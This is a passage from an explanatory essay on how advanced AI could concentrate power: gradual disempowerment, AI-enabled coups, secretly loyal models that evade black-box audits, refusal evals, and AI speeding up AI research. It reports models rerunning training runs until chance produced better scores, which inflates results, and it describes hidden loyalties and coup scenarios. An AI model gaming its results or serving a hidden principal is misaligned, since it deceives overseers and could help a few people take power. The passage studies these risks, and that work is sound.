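1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Organisations that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose to competitors that don't. Expecting this, people and companies invest less in human skills, which speeds up the change.
2. Wages shrink as a part of the economy, and with them most people's spending power. Production shifts towards whatever the remaining buyers want, which might be mostly more computing infrastructure.
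3. States come to rely on AI for tax revenue, security and the administration of law. Officials and soldiers who might have refused an order are no longer there to refuse it.
4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think redistribution, the obvious remedy, is enough. They argue that a government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens live on government payments instead, the government has leverage over them, and the payments protect them from poverty only as long as it remains willing to support them.

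In the milder outcome they describe, relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, people cannot reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could happen without a plot, as each company and government responds to competition.

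In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. In their scenario, most firms would first stop hiring juniors, later lay off the ones they had, and then automate the managers. Eventually some boards might replace the chief executive with AI.

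Drago and Laine argue that money would then buy more power than it does now. Today a rich investor has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and some of the best refuse because they care about something else. Anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI researcher as often as they liked. People with capital would therefore need other people less, and people with only their labour to sell would lose their main way of getting ahead.

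Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. Once most revenue comes from AI, they say, spending on schools, health and wages no longer pays for itself. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that leads some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have lost its economic motive for funding schools. Drago and Laine suggest that one warning sign would be a large rise in corporate taxes as a share of government revenue while income tax falls. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

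The two accounts disagree most about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly fear a permanent upper class descended from whoever held capital or worked at an AI company when labour lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect even the owners for long. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In their account, AI systems could come to make most decisions because people cannot follow them quickly enough, leaving no human with much control. That would be a disaster, but not extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, which requires a single actor or small group to hold the power.

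The remedies differ as well. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes individual people more capable and to spread it widely, so that the powerful keep needing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more these limits cost, the harder companies and countries will try to get around them. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

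*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long plateau would give governments time to adapt. Competitive pressure may also be weaker than the two accounts suggest. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could slow automation, and that culture and institutions are very slow to change. They still expect incentives to outweigh these obstacles in the long run.

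### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Most of this argument is about the future, but researchers can already test whether AI helps a government control people with fewer staff. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied the use of facial recognition by Chinese police. They took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database compiled automatically from news reports. They combined these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next.

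Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have more protests and more technology for unrelated reasons, so they also isolated the unrest that local weather helped to explain. Thunder and rain can affect whether people gather but have no obvious direct connection with police software budgets. With this method, the effect was larger, at roughly 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

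It was harder to find out whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually brings more unrest had a smaller effect in places that already had a lot of AI. An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases cut the effect by about a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, although cameras alone did not suppress unrest effectively. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run prefectures having both more AI and fewer protests.

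Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. Many of the new products were for commercial customers. Spending on repression therefore helped to fund innovation, which could in turn give the police better tools.

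The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to AI purchases. In two of the four main versions of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. Nobody assigned AI to prefectures at random, so some other difference between them could still affect the result. Censorship might distort the news reports, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

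The study supports the claim that AI can partly replace police officers and make unrest less likely. However, it covers only one technology in one country where the state was already powerful, and the police still needed people to run the systems. It measured success by whether unrest fell, so it doesn't show whether officials also became less willing to meet citizens' demands, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts they would.

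### Votes, law, property and new work

People do not lose their votes when they lose their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their support. The American elections of November 2026 suggest that voters can also defeat well-funded candidates. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can resist bad incentives, as they did in oil-rich Norway, and they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom hope to draw a pension themselves. Nobody has yet seen how well elections restrain a government that needs almost none of its voters for anything except their votes.

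Law also gives some protection, because rich people need courts to settle disputes with each other and to stop the state from taking their property. They would therefore have a motive to preserve the rule of law even in an economy without workers. But that motive doesn't necessarily extend to anyone else's rights. A legal system can reliably enforce contracts between billionaires and still offer little to a person with no property. Kulveit and colleagues add that the law could become too complicated for people to use without AI if AI drafts and interprets it.

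Capital also has many owners, including people who hold shares through a pension fund. If profits grow at the expense of wages, these people get back some of what workers lose. They get much less of the control. Anthropic, for example, caps its public shareholders' votes. People without savings would depend on redistribution, and Drago and Laine fear that governments competing for AI investment would hesitate to tax it.

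Companies also need customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of American GDP, so firms that sell to the public have a strong interest in people having money, and some might support generous public payments. But Drago and Laine argue that an economy can keep running on what the powerful want to buy from each other, such as land, energy, robots and chips. That seems possible in principle, but companies that now depend on ordinary consumers would lose a lot during the transition and would probably resist it.

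New jobs may replace the old ones, as they have after earlier waves of automation. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to cause some job losses in the short term and then create new, better-paid work, according to American Banker's *Fed Gov. Barr says AI may cause ‘dislocations’ in labor force*. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complicated ones, whereas AI might be able to do the new jobs too.

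*Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* both draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that share falls sharply but then levels off, wages drop and later recover. The long-run effect on wages therefore depends heavily on whether some valuable work remains that AI cannot do. Rising wages in the early years would not show that such work will remain, because wages also rise at first in the simulation where they collapse.

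### What workers' share of income shows so far

Economists track workers' position through the labour share, the part of income from production that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the labour share should be falling.

Workers' share of national income is falling in the United States. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports Barr's figure of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in the 1940s. Phillips' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) puts the series' peak at 66.2 per cent, in late 1960. Other measures show smaller falls. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that employees' wages and benefits fell from 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1980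 to 51.4 per cent, while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 per cent. Fortune (2026) cites a measure on which employees' compensation fell from 66.6 per cent in 1982 to 61.9 per cent, and notes that it has been lower in the past. In the series Kulveit and colleagues use, the share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because most of it happened before AI. Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, and Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) describes a trend that has been building for fifty years. McGeever's *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (2026) attributes the decline to workers' weaker bargaining power, changes in technology and globalisation. Between 1980 and 2025, productivity rose by more than 90 per cent and hourly pay by 33 per cent. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Roytburg's *Workers'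 share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), says most of the recent improvement in productivity also predates AI.

Some economists think that the official figures exaggerate the fall in labour's share. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* discusses research that attributes about a third of the fall to accounting, because many doctors, lawyers and consultants own the firms they work in, and some of what they earn by working now counts as business income. Haver Analytics objects that the official calculation does not remove indirect taxes such as customs duties, which have risen sharply and go to neither workers nor owners. Haver sees no decline in labour's share in the three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

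ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (2026) disputes that shareholders are taking the money. Between early 2015 and early 2026, dividends and interest paid by companies grew by 52 per cent, while the income of households and government grew by 72 per cent. Companies kept most of the growth in profits for reinvestment. This reasonably answers a complaint about shareholders' incomes, but it is less reassuring about power, because executives and boards decide how companies spend the profits they keep.

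Evidence from employment is also slight. In February 2026 Barr saw little sign that AI was raising unemployment, according to investingLive's notes on his speech. American Banker quotes him as saying the data may be starting to show a small effect in some sectors.

The labour share is an indirect measure of the leverage that the two political theories describe. Electricity grid operators earn a tiny fraction of national income, yet a country could lose its electricity supply if they all went on strike. Automating their jobs would barely change the labour share, but it would remove that leverage. Conversely, a pay cut for millions of workers could lower the labour share even if they remained just as hard to do without. To find out whether the powerful need fewer people, researchers would have to measure which activities still stop when people refuse to do them.

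## The argument that AI makes coups easier

A coup takes the active help of some people and the inaction of many others. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants can still stop a ruler by refusing orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concludes that if AI did their jobs, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The argument is that AI will become able to do this work, including fighting, and that some of the few people who control it will want more power and take the opportunity.

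The AI in this argument does not exist yet. It would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it could control robots that replace soldiers. The argument does not depend on one company dominating AI, although Forethought thinks that would make a coup much more likely.

### Why coups need other people

In a military coup, officers use the armed forces to replace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

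Some of these coups needed very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains how this can work in episode *46* of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They occupy important buildings, capture a radio station and announce that senior generals support them. If nobody objects in public, the announcement starts to look true. Even a majority that prefers the old government may give in, because its members cannot safely find out how many others agree with them.

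This rarely works in a mature democracy. Soldiers there are usually committed to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so few would believe the announcement. Civilian officials can also refuse. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. But a third official dismissed him, so a few refusals may only slow a leader down.

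Democracies have been less secure against executive coups. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Its leader needed supporters throughout, and had to offer them an ideology and plausible reasons for each step. New rulers also need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society refused to cooperate. With sufficiently capable AI, such a government could have replaced the people who refused.

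### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely. One is singular loyalty, which means AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. This could arise without anyone planning a coup. For example, an army facing a dangerous rival might buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the president and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order.

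Military AI systems already follow instructions and leave legal judgements to their human operators. Davidson thinks an American robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the intent of the Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it.

Another is secret loyalty. This would be more useful to an executive at an AI company whose models other institutions rely on than to a head of state, who can demand obedience openly. Davidson suggests that a plotter might succeed if only 10 per cent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

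Exclusive access means a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs or a government takeover of AI development could reduce the number of leading projects. Within a company, executives might also restrict a dangerous model to a few staff while keeping their own access, or replace the researchers who would otherwise have used it. But Forethought notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so competitors can often catch up within a year or two.

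Each of these conditions makes the others easier to achieve. A president with exclusive access to superhuman AI advisers could ask them how to get loyal systems accepted in the army. A company chief with the same access could create secret loyalties that outside inspectors lacked the skill to find. If openly loyal AI had already replaced the company's researchers, no employee would be left to refuse the work or report it. Secretly loyal models could then help the chief keep exclusive access by concealing how powerful the company's systems had become.

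Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate this with a fictional American government project in 2030. Its director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then has them make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The army buys those systems because nobody outside the project can detect the secret loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The story is coherent, but it requires the project's supervisors, the security testers and the army's buyers to fail one after another.

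A plotter could also hack an army's robots or secretly build a private force. Hacking would work only if the army had already automated much of its fighting, but a private force would work either way.

### The AI workforce of 2030

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI company could control the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The estimate can be rebuilt in four steps:

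1. A human brain does the equivalent of somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The company has enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second, which is the figure that the estimate implies.
3. If AI is as efficient as the brain, the company can run between 1 million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³).
4. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year. An average American worker does about 1,800, so the company has nearly five times as many workers as copies.

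Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate for the brain. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its chips to run workers, that it has enough useful work for them, and that each copy is as good as a person. The low figure is about 38 times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, but only a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who do research and development worldwide. The high figure therefore gives much stronger support than the low one to the prediction that AI companies could put far more labour into weapons research than the whole world does today.

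The computing power is still some way off. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so the estimate assumes the equivalent of 100 million H100s. If an H100's worth of computing costs $2 an hour, the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic will eventually pay SpaceX would rent the equivalent of about 2 million, or 2 per cent of the assumed total. Anthropic has other suppliers, but a company would probably need to expand a great deal to reach that total by 2030.

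The quality of AI workers is harder to judge. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If each agent counts as one person, that is about 490 years of human working time. But when Epoch AI, a research group, asked two leading models to invent a new way of training AI, one achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that a human method had produced and the other 2 per cent, according to its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). A company can already assemble a large AI workforce for some problems, but it cannot yet assume that the same workforce could run a research programme, let alone a government.

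### A president, a company chief and a general

The people best placed to attempt such a coup start with different advantages.

| Would-be ruler | Already controls | Still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal authority over the army and civil service, public legitimacy, influence over AI companies | Soldiers and officials who will break the law, direct control of AI development |
| AI company chief | The best models before their release, the computers that run them, the staff who train them | Legal authority, armed force, public legitimacy |
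| Military officer | Troops, weapons, a place in the chain of command | Legitimacy as a ruler, an AI developer, confidence that other units will go along |

A head of state has the simplest path to a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argues that military AI openly loyal to the head of state could be enough, even without superhuman strategic advice. A president with such an army could ignore one court ruling after another, have drones send demonstrators home, and dismiss any official who objected, until it was clear that nobody could stop them. They would not have to announce a coup or shoot protesters. Davidson considers rulers such as those of China and Russia especially well placed to do this, because they have already removed many of the checks on their power.

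A company chief would have to keep the plan secret for much longer. Years later, someone might apply a new test to a stored copy of a model and discover whom it served. Companies have helped arrange coups, most famously American fruit companies in Central America. But Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over its country. Armies operate those weapons with their own soldiers and buy them from several firms, obstacles that a single AI company supplying the software for autonomous weapons would not face.

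Automation might weaken a general. Robots could take orders directly from the president, and the officials who chose their software might have more influence over them than the officer commanding them in the field. The general would benefit mainly if the robots were loyal to their immediate commander.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a chance of about 40 per cent each, which multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a president or the head of a company could make the attempt. The figure is useful only as a sign of how seriously he takes the risk.

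### Tests of loyalty and refusal

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, showed that small models can have hidden loyalties. The models they studied favoured a particular politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors who could only question the finished models found nothing unless they were told which politician the models favoured, and even then they usually missed the loyalty. Checks of the training data did find signs of it. A model with this narrow bias is still far from one that could plan a coup on someone's behalf.

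There is also a mild example in a product in public use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that a frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This does not prove that anyone planted a loyalty, because a model could pick up such a habit by accident. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts behaviour as a secret loyalty only if someone caused it intentionally and did not disclose it.

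The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* warns that foreign governments may place people inside AI companies and gain influence over models that Americans rely on. It also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI. A model could plausibly serve only a limited number of people, and models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can help check another's.

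Other researchers have tested whether models refuse to help people take power. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including requests to build surveillance systems and weaken courts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted every direct request, and Google's resisted most. xAI's Grok complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. But all five complied almost every time when given a routine programming task on software plainly meant for repression.

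Martorell and colleagues found that models refused requests set in government more often than requests in other settings. When the requester claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled, which might slightly hinder a plotter who delegated the work to AI. But within any one type of request, models were not noticeably more likely to refuse people who were already dominant, and across all the power-shifting requests together they were only slightly more likely to do so. The people most capable of a coup would therefore get little extra scrutiny.

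AI models also don't reliably refuse to help with propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models with examples drawn from more than 2,100 operations by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad. Most models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful.

Refusals can also favour a ruler who has already seized power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even rules that are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. After a coup, these refusals could make AI less useful to the resistance. Hall makes the related point that a private company should not be able to overrule an elected government by deciding which of its requests are authoritarian.

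All these tests used ordinary access to models, but Forethought points out that OpenAI keeps research versions that it has trained not to refuse. A president might be able to demand something similar. Refusals can stop a minor official or an ordinary user, but high refusal rates in these tests are weak evidence that models would refuse the people this argument is mainly about.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

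Armies may automate too slowly for this to matter soon. They have good reasons to test autonomous weapons carefully, and they already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson concedes that a real army would have hundreds of AI systems controlling different kinds of equipment, and that a company might be unable to keep secret control of them all. Forethought replies that competition between countries could lead armies to rush purchases, and that past coups needed only a small part of the army.

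The reply about small coups is weaker than it looks. Ten soldiers could take power in Ghana because the rest of the army did not stop them. If soldiers in a democracy saw a few battalions of robots seize the capital, they would learn nothing about what their human colleagues wanted. They might stand aside because they expected to lose, but only if the robots were a serious military threat, which would require much more automation.

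Rivals with comparable AI could also intervene to stop a coup. Forethought expected the number of leading developers to shrink, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still have frontier models in late 2026. Davidson agrees that having even two independent companies helps a lot, since an army could use both and have each inspect the other's systems. Competition protects a country better against the head of a company than against a president, because the opposition might get excellent advice from a competitor's AI but could not install it on the government's robots.

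Would-be rulers also have to trust their own AI. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI has secret goals of its own. He said company chiefs already live comfortably, so even a 5 per cent chance of handing the world to a rogue system might deter them. Davidson answered that a company could have much better tests than outsiders do, and that if it was already willing to sell the model, making it loyal might not add much risk. Filan replied that a plotter would need to deploy the AI in armies faster than a cautious company would, and Davidson accepted that this gives some hope. Fear of misaligned AI will not deter a leader who wrongly trusts their system, and their coup could succeed at first but leave the AI in a position to take over from them.

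Finally, AI may not be capable enough. Davidson expected persuasion to develop before strategic planning, because models can learn from many examples of persuasive writing but get little clear feedback on political plans. He recalled an experiment on Reddit in which AI comments scored among the most persuasive, although the researchers had broken the forum's rules and were not expected to publish it. In 2026, AI's hacking ability attracted more attention.

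### Who should have access to Mythos?

Anthropic decided in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff and a few customers, and later extended it to organisations that maintain important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

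Mythos made a coup through hacking somewhat more plausible, even though no country has a fully automated army to hijack. A small group with such a model could disrupt communications or power supplies during a disputed election with fewer skilled helpers than before. Supporters of restricted access argue that defenders need time to prepare, and that competitors and open-weight models will eventually have similar abilities. Forethought had itself recommended using powerful hacking tools to protect critical systems before sharing the tools more widely.

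Critics object that the restrictions create the kind of exclusive access the coup report warns about. A private company decides which organisations are important enough to protect and whom it trusts with a tool that could harm a state. Governments left off the list must either depend on that company or accept that they cannot fully defend their own networks. Coup plotters would also have a reason to infiltrate or pressure whoever controls access. These concerns apply even if Anthropic has behaved well, because its future leaders and any competitor that took the lead would hold the same power.

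Repairs have been slow. In a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). Defenders may therefore need much more time than a short period of restricted access gives them.

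Anthropic has since widened access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public is therefore no longer far behind in most kinds of work, but Anthropic still decides who may use the model's most dangerous abilities.

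## Whether an early lead in AI becomes permanent

A small group with the best AI could seize power more easily if its competitors stayed far behind. In late 2026 the leading developers are only months apart. Whether a lead of that size could become permanent depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement and how quickly others can copy the leader's advances.

### Who has the models, chips and computing power

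A few companies dominate each stage of AI production.

| Stage | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Anthropic and OpenAI | United States, with Chinese developers some months behind |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with over two-thirds of AI compute | United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with 83 per cent of sales by value | United States |
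| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips | Taiwan |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's capability index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models are always months behind American ones on tests of general ability.

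The companies that own most of the compute also rent it to others, so the leading developers use less of it than the table might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total is equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half. A newcomer could rent some of the rest, although the leaders could too.

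Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the total's growth at 2.6 times in a year. If that rate continues, a company that keeps a 15 per cent share would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s in the second half of 2029. Forethought's estimate of a 2030 AI workforce implies the same amount of compute, so a company could reach it without driving out any competitor.

### Why size helps

Developing a frontier model costs a great deal before anyone uses it. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

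Developing an AI model costs far more than serving one more customer. Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion a year on development and $20 on serving each customer. A firm with 100 million customers has costs of $30 per customer, while a firm with 10 million has costs of $120. The larger firm can profitably charge $40, a price that would ruin the smaller one. This advantage is weaker than in ordinary software, because every answer from an AI model uses some compute.

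Chips are also scarce, so a newcomer with plenty of money may still have to wait for them. Companies that reserved capacity years ahead, as Anthropic did with Google and Amazon, are better placed. But if the leader doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants its model, some of those customers will go to a competitor.

All this favours large companies, but not necessarily the ones that started first. OpenAI set off the spending boom, but You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, if the faster-growing company started at half its rival's spending, it would catch up in less than two and a half years, provided investors or customers kept paying for it.

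### How a lead can grow

Suppose two firms each have an AI whose capability doubles every 6 months, and one firm is 3 months ahead. The leader's AI is then 2^(3/6) ≈ 1.41 times as capable as the follower's. A year later, both have doubled twice and the ratio is still 1.41.

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's changes if better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. A simple formula for this is x = 1/(T − t), where x is capability, t is time in months, and T is the month in which x would become infinite. The percentage growth rate is proportional to capability (dx/dt = x²), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is 12 for the leader, its first doubling takes six months, its second three months and its third six weeks. If T is 15 for the follower, the ratio is (15 − t)/(12 − t).

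The table compares these cases with a third, in which the leader starts with 15 units of capability, the follower starts with 12, and each adds one unit a month.

| Month | Ratio with steady additions | Ratio with steady doubling | Ratio with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 11.9 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 31 |

In every column, the follower reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader. When growth accelerates, that delay eventually leaves the follower far behind in capability.

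Nothing real becomes infinite, so the accelerating formula must stop working before month 12. Research might get harder faster than AI gets better at it, or experiments might run short of chips, since nobody can double the number of chip factories in six weeks. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* connects with physical bottlenecks. The follower could also shorten its delay by copying the leader.

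If growth stopped at some limit, the lead would disappear. Suppose neither firm's AI can go beyond x = 10, which the leader reaches in month 11.9. The leader is then 31 times ahead, but the follower reaches the same limit in month 14.9 and draws level. The leader would keep its advantage only by doing something irreversible in those three months, such as disabling the follower's data centres or taking control of a government. A follower that expected this might act first.

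A leader can also choose to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Competitors can hardly rely on such a voluntary pause.

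### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks up to late October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

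There are other reasons for caution. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

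In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gave AI too much credit for that acceleration. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI triples the amount of research labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the chips triple too, it becomes three times as fast. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more chips for them, and that counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

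Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were right, the same formula implies that 12 times the labour with no extra chips would make progress only about 3.9 times as fast.

AI still mostly assists human researchers at Anthropic. According to company figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and has taken some part in more than 90 per cent of it.

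Models have done much worse when left to innovate alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment in which two leading models tried to match a human invention they had not seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by reusing older methods. The improvement was 15 per cent of the human gain, or 35 per cent before allowing for the fact that its method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

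Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. They wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. A company that used models like these as researchers would need people to check all their work, which would reduce the time saved.

Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper during training, fell short of the original result, though it came closest by partly rebuilding the paper's method. In a separate study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

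METR's findings and these experiments are compatible, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But a single jump to twice the speed doesn't produce the runaway lead in the example, because a firm whose doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then stays there is still growing at a steady rate. A runaway lead would require the speed to keep rising. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they expect models to improve, since recent ones do far better than those from a year earlier. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI researcher that can advance the field.

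### Ideas or chips

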